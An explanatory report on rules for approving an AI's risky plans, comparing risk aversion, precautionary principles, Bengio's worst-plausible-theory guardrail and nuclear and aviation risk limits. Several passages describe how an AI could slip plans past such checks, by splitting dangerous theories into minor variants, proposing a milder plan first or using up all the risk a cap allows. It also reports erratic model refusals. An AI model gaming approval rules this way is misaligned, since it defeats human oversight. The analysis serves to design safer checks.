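Which role fits depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser stakes all of a cautious saver's savings on one bet and wins. The saver has lost nothing if caution is only a strategy for having enough money, but if caution also matters in itself, the adviser has wronged the saver despite making them richer. Most people seem to be cautious. In one set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and 13–29% were risk-neutral.

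Copying a user's attitude to risk is hard, because people's answers to hypothetical lotteries change with how the questions are asked and the size of the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 is more reliable. But they favour the off-the-shelf tool, partly because some users would choose reckless settings that endanger others, and partly because developers share responsibility for what their agents do.

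Developers worried about blame have a reason to make their agents too cautious, because courts compensate people for losses more readily than for missed gains. Buchak has defended a cautious default on moral grounds. She argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-avoidant one within reason. For example, a carpool driver needs everyone's permission to set off with broken seatbelts, but not to fix them first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this argument assumes the point in dispute, that missed benefits matter less than losses.

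The objection is strong for people in the river basin, where refusing the weather programme would lead to about 200 deaths. It does not apply to people elsewhere, because they would share the risk of collapse without any benefit, and even a risk-neutral person would refuse that.

### The attitudes AI agents already have

The AI that proposes a plan also has an attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose it, and this affects which plans people see. A risk-neutral AI might propose the weather programme, while a risk-averse one might discard it and propose a plan that safely saves 100 people.

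In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured models' attitudes to risk by offering them a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They recorded the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling, with about 9.5 indicating risk neutrality. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 and the newer GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Newer models were mostly closer to neutral, and the story around the numbers affected their choices less. Older models could usually calculate the expected value too, but the story more often overrode it in their choices.

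Some models were more cautious when playing for a person than for themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 9.10 to 7.98, and GPT-5.6 didn't change. If Kimi used Buchak's rule with a power weighting, its caution for humans would imply a k of about 1.3, and the weather programme would be worth about 177 lives. But choices on an even bet are weak evidence of how a model would treat a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse, and Mikaelson and colleagues say low probabilities of extreme outcomes still need study.

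Tests on small plans also might not show how an agent would treat a large one, because its risk aversion can change with the stakes. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty, and Opus 5 went from giving up about 5% to 15%.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated a model's estimate of how dangerous a situation was from its choice of what to do. They gave six models and 100 people tasks in flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the models ranked in the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, so choosing a different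 model may not give a user the attitude they want.

Developers could try to train their agents to be more cautious. A risk-averse AI has more reason to accept a modest, certain benefit than to gamble on escaping human control, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explores such training as a way to make cooperation with misaligned systems feasible. The training also strengthened the models' preference for immediate rewards, and the paper advises against using it as a safety layer until researchers understand such side effects. A model's own caution can also be erratic. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer one question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. An approval rule with a written value of k would at least give the same answer in either order.

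## Precautionary rules and rules for uncertain probabilities

Precautionary rules are for decisions where nobody has the probability that a risk-averse rule needs, or nobody trusts the one they have. Much of their appeal comes from past mistakes, such as letting people go on using asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. For many workers, the proof came too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural because people who agree on "better safe than sorry" have turned it into very different rules.

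### Choosing by the worst outcome

The simplest version is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. Anyone following maximin would refuse the weather programme, because the worst outcome of approving it is a global collapse, while the worst outcome of refusing it is that life in the basin goes on as before.

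They would also refuse if the reporter put the chance of collapse at 10⁻⁴⁰, or if the programme saved a million people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem using two options, one that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better. It does so even if each option has a 99% chance of its higher outcome, which makes the average outcomes 6.99 and 14.9.

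Maximin also gives no reason to choose between approving and refusing the plan if a collapse could happen either way, for instance through an unrelated volcanic eruption. The worst outcome is then the same for both options.

Under a related rule, *minimax regret*, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have in the same circumstances. Refusing the programme risks a regret of 200 lives and approving it risks a regret of 8 billion, so this rule also favours refusal.

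Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices, as in Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical may save the lake, or the lake may recover without it, or it may die anyway. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water counts as −5. The worst result of treating the lake is −17 and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so leaving it alone is the maximin choice. But the largest regret from leaving it alone is 7, if the chemical would have worked, and the largest regret from treating it is 5, so treating it is the minimax regret choice. Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary rule here, because precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

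### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended using maximin, but only when four conditions all hold. He drew on John Rawls for these conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists.

| Condition | Famine | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure | No, correcting for error barely changes the figure | Arguably, since the corrected figure is mostly a guess |
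| People care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees | Doubtful, the gain is 200 lives | Doubtful, unless nothing could make up for a collapse |
| The option that maximin rejects could have an unacceptable outcome | Yes | Yes |
| The threat is realistic | Yes | Only if someone can describe how the programme would cause it |

The famine doesn't meet the first condition, so people have to judge it by some other rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies to the collapse. Jonathan Aldred, who defends the rule, reads the second condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone who thinks of a collapse this way would give up 200 lives to avoid the risk, but would also give up 2 million.

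Gardiner's rule also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. A basin already facing a drought famine has no acceptable minimum, so the rule doesn't apply there, although the people there need guidance most. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues from the varied safety practices of navigational systems that no single decision rule captures precaution. That seems right, but an approval rule doesn't have to capture everything people mean by "precaution".

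### Plausible catastrophes and the burden of proof

A *catastrophe principle* forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe. If a bare possibility is enough, the principle is useless because, as the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out, no one can prove that a given precaution won't also lead to a catastrophe. Defenders therefore require the threat to be plausible.

The philosopher David Resnik's version calls for reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a good fit with accepted theory. A plausible threat can still be almost certain not to happen. A strict prohibition would therefore rule out the weather programme once somebody described a credible route to collapse, despite the figure of 1 in a billion. Resnik requires only measures that are effective, cost-effective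 and in proportion to the threat, so close monitoring of the first few seasons might be enough.

Other versions of the precautionary principle also assign the burden of proof. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread in 1998 and agreed that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear it. They also wanted an open and democratic process that included everyone potentially affected, which would be everyone in the world in the case of the weather programme.

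A rule that puts the burden of proof on the proponent needs a standard of proof, because nobody can prove that a collapse is impossible. If the standard is "show that the probability is below 1 in 100 million", the rule becomes a probability cap. The burden is also lighter for an AI. A chemical company has to pay for years of trials, and the expense discourages some bad ideas, but an AI can write a thousand-page safety case in minutes. The burden would only be effective if people required evidence that the AI couldn't produce by itself, such as outside reviews or records from earlier programmes.

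The best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is much weaker. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls this close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would wait for full certainty. The Rio wording does not forbid the weather programme, and officials in a basin facing drought could even cite it in the programme's favour.

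### When every option carries a grave risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. In the basin where refusing the programme leaves a 3 in 10,000 chance of famine, approving it also risks a catastrophe, so a rule against plausible catastrophes forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks people don't notice this because they apply the principle to some risks and ignore others. His objection applies to catastrophe principles but not to maximin, which always permits the option with the least bad worst outcome.

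Daniel Steel, who defended the principle in 2014, replies that a precaution must be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. If a version forbids both approving and refusing a plan, its standard of evidence or its threshold of harm is too low, and people should raise it until the version allows at least one option. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

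This answers the charge of paralysis, but more than one version of the rule can be consistent. Suppose past droughts have caused famines in the basin, and no weather programme has ever caused one. Under one version, only harms that would kill at least a billion people count, and any credible mechanism is enough evidence. This version forbids the programme and allows refusal. Under another, harms that would kill at least 100,000 people count, but only if something similar has happened before, so it forbids refusal and allows the programme. Since both versions are consistent, people have to choose between them on other grounds, and they should do so before they know which plan they will be judging.

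Steel and most other defenders also accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. Stefánsson shows that this is hard to do coherently. One way is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose people ignore any difference below 1 in 100 million in the chance of a collapse:

- Plan A carries no such chance.
- Plan B adds a chance of 6 in a billion and saves 200 people.
- Plan C adds another 6 in a billion and saves 200 more.

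People prefer B to A and C to B because each increase in risk is too small to count. But C is riskier than A by 12 in a billion, which does count, so they also prefer A to C, which makes their preferences circular. An AI could get C approved by proposing B first.

The alternative is to ignore every catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold. Stefánsson proves that this avoids circular rankings but violates another condition, roughly that a ranking of whole policies should reflect the rankings of their parts. In practice, people could no longer judge policies one at a time and would have to assess at once everything they will ever consider. Steel responds by rejecting some of the conditions these proofs assume.

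### Is there any work left for precaution?

Because the reporter supplies a probability, a precautionary rule may not add anything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion applies when nobody can state precise probabilities, while risk-avoidance applies even when the probabilities are precise.

When people have a precise probability that they trust, the first reason no longer applies. The second still does, but a risk-averse rule already accounts for it through a value of k or a fraction of worst cases that people can see and dispute. Adding a precautionary rule would count the same caution twice. Stefánsson thinks most people would agree that well-corroborated probabilities, such as long-run frequencies, call for maximizing some form of expected value, which may be risk-weighted.

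A probability can be precise without being well corroborated. The reporter's 1 in 10,000 for famine could come from a century of harvest records or from averaging several theories that disagree widely. Steel applies the precautionary principle even to some cases with known probabilities. Under scientific uncertainty, he and other defenders of the principle would not maximize expected value just because someone had turned rough judgments into exact numbers. The same caution is reasonable for the corrected probability of collapse.

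Another proposal puts the caution into the estimate itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas recommended giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics answer that this would distort people's picture of the world and eventually do more harm than good. A truthful reporter should instead show how uncertain its estimate is.

### Reports that come as a range

Suppose the reporter puts the chance of famine somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and has no basis for preferring any part of that range. If we ignore the collapse, the programme breaks even when the chance of famine is about 1 in 500. Its expected net effect ranges from about 199 lives saved at the low end of the range to about 802 lives lost at the high end.

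The cautious rule is to judge the plan by the worst probability in the range, which here means refusing it. This rule also leads people to turn down good plans. Suppose they see 100 plans like this one, and the true chance of famine is 1 in 10,000 for each. Each plan would have saved about 190 lives on average, so refusing all of them would mean about 19,000 more deaths. Refusing them all would be right only if more than about 19% of the plans had a chance of famine at the top of the range.

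A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz averages the plan's value at the two ends of the range, with a fixed weight on the worse end. Here people would refuse the plan if that weight were above about 20%. They have to defend their choice of weight, but they can set it once for many plans.

Judging by the worst probability also penalizes options that people know little about. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) simulates a car that can drive directly past a hazard or take a detour. No square in the middle of the detour is a hazard, but the car's limited data can't rule out a crash probability of about 0.19% in each. Over 25 squares, the worst-case crash probability reaches 4.6%. The car chooses the detour only if it has sampled those squares often enough. A worst-case rule could likewise rank a safe but novel plan below a dangerous one with a long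 record.

Whether people can approve a plan depends on how the reporter chooses the ends of the range. If the reporter includes every probability that it can't rule out with certainty, the range runs from almost 0 to almost 1, and people can't approve any plan.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an exact way to draw that line. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others can outweigh the member who is right, and the average can be too low. The committee can avoid underestimating the harm by using the highest estimate, since that is at least as high as the right member's.

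Bengio's early 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, had outlined this approach, proposing that an action be rejected if any plausible theory predicts major harm. The later paper defines "plausible" by comparing how well supported the theories are. Each theory starts with a *prior*, its weight before any evidence. The evidence turns this into a *posterior*, which is higher for theories that predicted the evidence well. People then choose a number α between 0 and 1 and list the theories from highest to lowest posterior. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it, so a smaller α lets in more theories.

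Suppose the reporter has three theories of how the weather programme affects harvests:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of famine |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second | 0.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 in 20 |

The average, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.07%. With α at 0.05, the second theory is included because its posterior is above the threshold of 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05. The third theory's threshold is also 0.05, and it is excluded because its posterior is only 0.01. With α at 0.01, its threshold falls to exactly 0.01, so it is included. The values below again leave out the collapse.

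| Rule | Chance of famine used | Value of the programme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | about 0.07% | 132 lives saved | approve |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.05 | 0.1% | 100 lives saved | approve |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.01 | 5% | 4,810 lives lost | refuse |

The reporter's beliefs are the same in every row, but lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the probability by 50 and changes the decision from approval to rejection. At α = 0.011, the third theory would be excluded again and people would approve the plan.

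The verdict also depends on how the reporter divides up its theories. If it split the third theory into two variants with a posterior of 0.005 each, neither would count as plausible at α = 0.01, and the calculation would leave out the danger. The weighted average would stay the same. An AI that had learned to split dangerous possibilities into separate, highly detailed variants could therefore get plans past this rule without misstating any probability.

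### What the bound guarantees

Proposition 4.5, the theorem behind the rule, requires only that α be smaller than δ multiplied by the prior of the true theory. People choose δ, which is the risk they are willing to take that the guarantee fails. If α meets this condition, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories. This holds at every time and for every action under consideration, even if the world changes as evidence comes in.

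The proof tracks the true theory's posterior, which misleading evidence can lower. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by this posterior behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a share ever rises to 20 times its starting price is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise people could make money on average by buying it and selling if it reached that price. So the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is also at most 1 in 20. If α is lower than a twentieth of that prior, the true theory has at least a 19 in 20 chance of always staying on the list of plausible theories. While it is on the list, the highest estimate of harm from the list is at least as high as the true theory's own.

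In the famine example, suppose each theory had a prior of 1 in 3. If people accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, any α below about 0.0167 is small enough. They could choose 0.016, which excludes the third theory, and approve the programme. If they accept only a 1% chance of failure, α has to be below about 0.0033, which puts the third theory on the list, so they refuse. The theorem replaces an arbitrary choice of α with a choice of δ, the accepted chance of failure. δ at least has a clear meaning, but people still have to choose it.

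α has to be much smaller when there are more theories. If the true theory is one of a million with equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 1 in 20 million. A list that long will probably include some theory under which almost any plan is dangerous.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a game with ten levers, called arms. Each arm is described by ten random yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its "yes" features that are on a hidden list, and the actual reward varies randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from each reward.

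If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The experimenters set the threshold at roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and the experimenters ran 10,000 games in each setting. Before every step, a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit. They compared four guardrails:

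- One used the weighted average over all the possible lists.
- One used the worst plausible theory, as in Proposition 4.5, with various values of α.
- One used the single theory with the highest product of posterior and chance of harm. This rule comes from an earlier theorem, which assumes independent evidence from an unchanging source, and the game breaks that assumption.
- One "cheated" by using the true chance of an explosion.

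With a strict limit, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions and the weighted average allowed none. With a limit of 10% per step, both often allowed explosions. The limit was at fault rather than the estimates, because an agent that took a 10% risk at every step would have about a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps. The weighted average also generally earned less than the cheating guardrail because it didn't know the true theory.

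The results for the worst plausible theory depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but with the 10% limit, early explosions eventually cut the rewards short. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so the agent was safe but earned very little. The guardrail based on the single theory was about as cautious.

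Between these extremes, the worst-theory guardrail did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward, which is disappointing given that it is the more complicated rule. The theorem also gave little support to the values of α that performed reasonably. With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, and at values that low the guardrail became extremely conservative.

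A second test measured how often the worst plausible theory overestimated the danger, as it is supposed to. When α was large, it overestimated far more often than the theorem requires, but it usually underestimated the danger for arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. A high overall success rate can hide failures on dangerous plans, so anyone testing a reporter should check its record on those plans separately.

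### Overcaution

Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among six open problems. Some simple theory may fit any amount of evidence and still wrongly predict that a harmless action is harmful, and they don't yet have a limit on how much this would restrict an agent. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. In a plain-language summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio aims for moderate overcaution, meaning estimates that are neither below the true risk nor far above it.

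When the most cautious theory predicts serious harm from a single large plan, people can do better by investigating that theory than by refusing the plan outright. In the famine example, the third theory has a posterior of only 1% but accounts for about three-quarters of the average risk, so it is the obvious one to investigate. A year's study that settled whether it is true would raise the expected value from 132 lives to about 160, even after subtracting the 20 lives lost to the delay.

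In the successor design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues return to a weighted average instead of searching for the worst theory, and add a margin for the predictor's own errors. If the limit on the probability of famine is 0.2% and the predictor's estimates are usually within 0.05 percentage points of the ideal average, the design should pass only plans with an estimated probability below 0.15%. The three-theory programme, at about 0.07%, would pass.

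A fixed margin is much less useful for the collapse, where the break-even probability is about 1 in 40 million. The margin would have to be smaller than that, because with a larger one the guardrail would block every plan, including those with no risk of collapse. A margin that small would require a predictor accurate to within 1 in 40 million, which is hard to imagine.

### Theories missing from the list

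The theorem requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, an assumption called *realizability*. Without it, the posterior can fail to settle, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Suppose a coin is fair, but only two theories have any prior weight, one that it favours heads and one that it favours tails to the same degree. As the tosses continue forever, the posterior swings infinitely often between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

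*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum draft that the moderators' filter rejected as AI-written, argues that this assumption hides the original problem. People could know that the bound holds only if they knew that the system's theories include an adequate model of the world, and that knowledge would already give them most of what they wanted from the bound. The argument is sound regardless of who or what wrote it, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* treats the same assumption as a weakness of Bayesian agents in general.

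The draft's claim that the guarantee has no fallback is too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that when the evidence consists of independent observations from one unchanging source, the posterior can concentrate on whichever theories come closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall may still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. The draft's objection that the proofs work only for a countable set of theories (one that could be written as a list, even an endless one) matters less, because every possible computer program fits on such a list.

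Bengio had already argued in the 2024 essay that missing theories are the serious danger, since a spurious theory only makes the system too cautious. The proposed remedy is to have the system read everything people have written, so that it considers any human theory that fits the evidence. The system should then foresee any harm that a scientist could foresee using one of those theories.

People can partly check whether the reporter's list is complete. Before deciding on the weather programme, they could collect every published account of how weather modification might go wrong, and ask the reporter for each account's posterior probability and the chance of collapse it implies. If the reporter left one out, they would have found a flaw in its analysis. Even if it covered them all, it could still be missing a mechanism that nobody has thought of, so the highest estimate on its list needs the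 same correction for a possible flaw in the analysis as any other reported probability.

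## Limits borrowed from nuclear and aviation regulation

A probability cap seems easier to defend than a value for α or k, or a fraction of worst cases. Nobody else uses those numbers, but people can borrow a cap from an industry that has managed rare disasters for decades. Nuclear and aviation regulators publish figures as small as the ones in the reporter's table. However, they chose each figure to solve a practical problem in one industry, and its meaning for an AI's plan depends on how they arrived at it.

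### The American safety goals

For decades, American regulators had no figure for acceptable nuclear risk. They required engineers to design reactors to withstand a set of pessimistic hypothetical accidents, and until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought demands for a more explicit standard. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025, covers the seven years of proposals that followed.

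In 1986 the commission adopted two goals in words. Nobody should bear a significant extra risk because of a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. It then put figures on these goals:

- For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
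- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed converts these limits into yearly chances of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. Those figures imply that the guidance assumes about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and about 1 in 500 dies of cancer.

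The commission chose the 0.1% figure by judgment, thinking it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a plant exceeding this figure would not necessarily pose a significant risk.

Estimates of deaths outside a plant are very uncertain, so regulators mostly work with events inside it. They want the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, and they want the containment building to fail in no more than 1 in 10 of those accidents. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 a year for a *large early release*, meaning radiation that escapes before the people nearby can leave. NRC staff estimated that a plant at this level would just meet the goal for prompt deaths. The release frequency matches that goal if such a release would kill about 1 in 20 of the people within a mile.

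An earlier stand-in for the health goals worked badly. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but didn't define the term. After years of trying to define it, the staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commission let them stop. People judging an AI's plan could make the same mistake if they set a limit on a warning sign instead of on the harm itself.

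The NRC also considered giving large accidents extra weight. In 1980 its advisory committee proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 100 people would count as about 250 deaths. With that weighting, the famine would count as 1 million deaths and the collapse as about 765 billion. The weather programme's expected loss would rise from 18 lives to about 865, far more than the 200 it would save. The NRC left this weighting out of its own 1982 proposal.

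### Goals that are not limits

A reactor can miss these figures and still be legal, because an operator gets a licence by complying with the NRC's regulations. In 1990 the NRC decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It uses the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. It excluded sabotage from the goals in 1983 because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and the goals set no figure for contaminated land.

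As of the 2025 NRC history, the policy had not changed since 1986, although the staff had proposed a revision in 2001. In March 2026 the commission finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Applicants who use Part 53 must propose an overall measure of a plant's risk and a level for it to meet. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) had called this requirement a departure from earlier practice.

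The 1986 health goals are one acceptable way to meet this requirement, but applicants may propose another. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) rejected one commenter's request to write the health goals into the rule and another's request for a definite set of acceptable numbers. It also wrote that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) lists the proposal on the health goals among those that changed before the final version.

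The goals were still in use in 2026, but they are not the legal limit on nuclear risk. They may soon change, since a separate NRC proposal describes a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations.

### The British limits and the duty between them

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explained the country's upper limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If an activity gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the regulator treats the risk as intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. Below 1 in a million a year, it treats the risk as broadly acceptable. The limit for the public is a tenth of the limit for workers, which is 1 in 1,000 a year and roughly matches the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. A risk of 1 in a million adds very little to the risks of everyday life.

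Between the two limits, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is *reasonably practicable*. The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel. An employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a monitoring network would halve the weather programme's famine risk, saving 5 lives on average over ten years. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit would be worth about £10 million. No statute defines "grossly disproportionate", but since an inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, regulators have discussed cost limits of about 2 to 10 times the benefit. The basin's government would therefore have to build the network if it cost less than £20 million, and perhaps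 if it cost up to £100 million.

This duty would suit AI plans well because it requires people to ask what they would have to give up for a safer version, even when a plan already passes. A cap gives nobody a reason to improve such a plan. An AI can produce hundreds of versions with little effort, so people could see what they would give up for each reduction in risk before they decide.

The United States has a similar principle for radiation, that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", but the NRC is trying to drop it. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reported in July that the commission would keep its maximum doses and replace the principle with specific protective measures that get stricter as doses approach the maximum. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove ambiguity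 without lowering standards, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases. The change was still in preparation in late August, according to Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

Supporters of the change have a point about predictability, because a duty to do better has no obvious end. They also expect doses to stay far below the maximum, since working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive. An AI may have no similar reason to keep the risk of its plan far below a limit. If people approved plans by a cap alone, the AI could propose taking all the risk the cap allows for a slightly larger benefit.

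### A limit for large accidents

Limits on each person's risk do not distinguish a hazard that kills people one at a time from one that kills them all at once. The British regulator therefore added a criterion for *societal risk*, the risk of many deaths in one event. It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The regulator based this figure on its earlier examination of how much risk society was prepared to tolerate from the oil and chemical plants around Canvey Island in the Thames estuary.

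The criterion sets only one point, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people, so it has to be extended to cover larger accidents. The simplest way is to halve the permitted chance each time the number of deaths doubles. An accident that kills 100,000 people is 2,000 times as deadly as one that kills 50, so its permitted chance is 1 in 10 million a year.

Some regulators are stricter with large accidents. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites reduce the permitted chance of an accident with the square of the number of deaths. Extending the British figure in that way would allow a famine that kills 100,000 people only once in 20 billion years. The two extensions give limits that differ by a factor of 2,000, and the Canvey Island case provides no basis for choosing between them.

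### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known figure in aviation is that a catastrophic failure should have a chance of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it to British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours.
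2. Roughly 10% of them were due to the aircraft's systems, so the chance of a severe accident from all systems together should be below 1 in 10 million per hour.
3. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 1 in a billion.

Only the first step is based on accident records, and its figure is rounded. The second is a rough estimate, and the third is an assumption made for convenience. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes combined did in the 1960s.

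The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed with it have been acceptably safe in service. It warns that the figure is neither a target for accident rates nor enough by itself to show that a design complies, particularly if experience suggests that the failure can happen. For the rarest failures, a result up to three times the limit can still count as meeting it. A "catastrophic" failure is one that causes at least two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less serious failures may happen more often, with a permitted chance of about 1 in 10 million per hour for a failure that could kill a few people and 1 in 100,000 for one that might injure passengers.

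### No single failure

A separate rule, which has no numerical limit, requires engineers to assume that any one component can fail during a flight and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. This applies however unlikely the failure is, even if they calculate that it happens once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes a few exceptions. One covers a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception. Another covers a failure that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare operating or weather conditions. Some brake failures, jammed flight controls and bursting engine rotors come under other rules.

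Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two backup computers share a mistaken specification, the mistake counts as a single failure. The rule guards against multiplying the small failure probabilities of safeguards that could all fail together.

The rule depends on people recognising which failures would be catastrophic. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a faulty reading from one sensor could cause software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed unintended activation of the software as less serious than catastrophic, which allowed it to rely on one sensor. This failure contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

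The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for evacuation equipment rather than a probability, because emergency evacuations vary so much that the agency could not define scenarios for calculating one. People could likewise require particular features or tests for the parts of an AI's plan where the reported probability is mostly a guess.

### The weather programme under each limit

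The table applies these figures to the reported probabilities, spread evenly over the ten years.

| Limit | Allowed | Weather programme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US goal for prompt deaths near a plant | 1 in 2 million a year for each person | 1 in 10 million (famine) | passes |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million a year for each person | 1 in 10 million (famine) | passes |
| British large-accident criterion, extended to 100,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100,000 | fails by a factor of 100 |
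| British large-accident criterion, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion a year | 1 in 10 billion | fails by a factor of 80 |
| Aviation figure for one catastrophic failure | about 1 in a billion per hour | 1.1 in a billion (famine) | passes, within the FAA's tolerance |

The programme's risk is well below both individual limits. But if all the famine deaths fell on the poorest tenth of residents, their risk would be 1 in a million a year, equal to the British lower level and twice the American goal.

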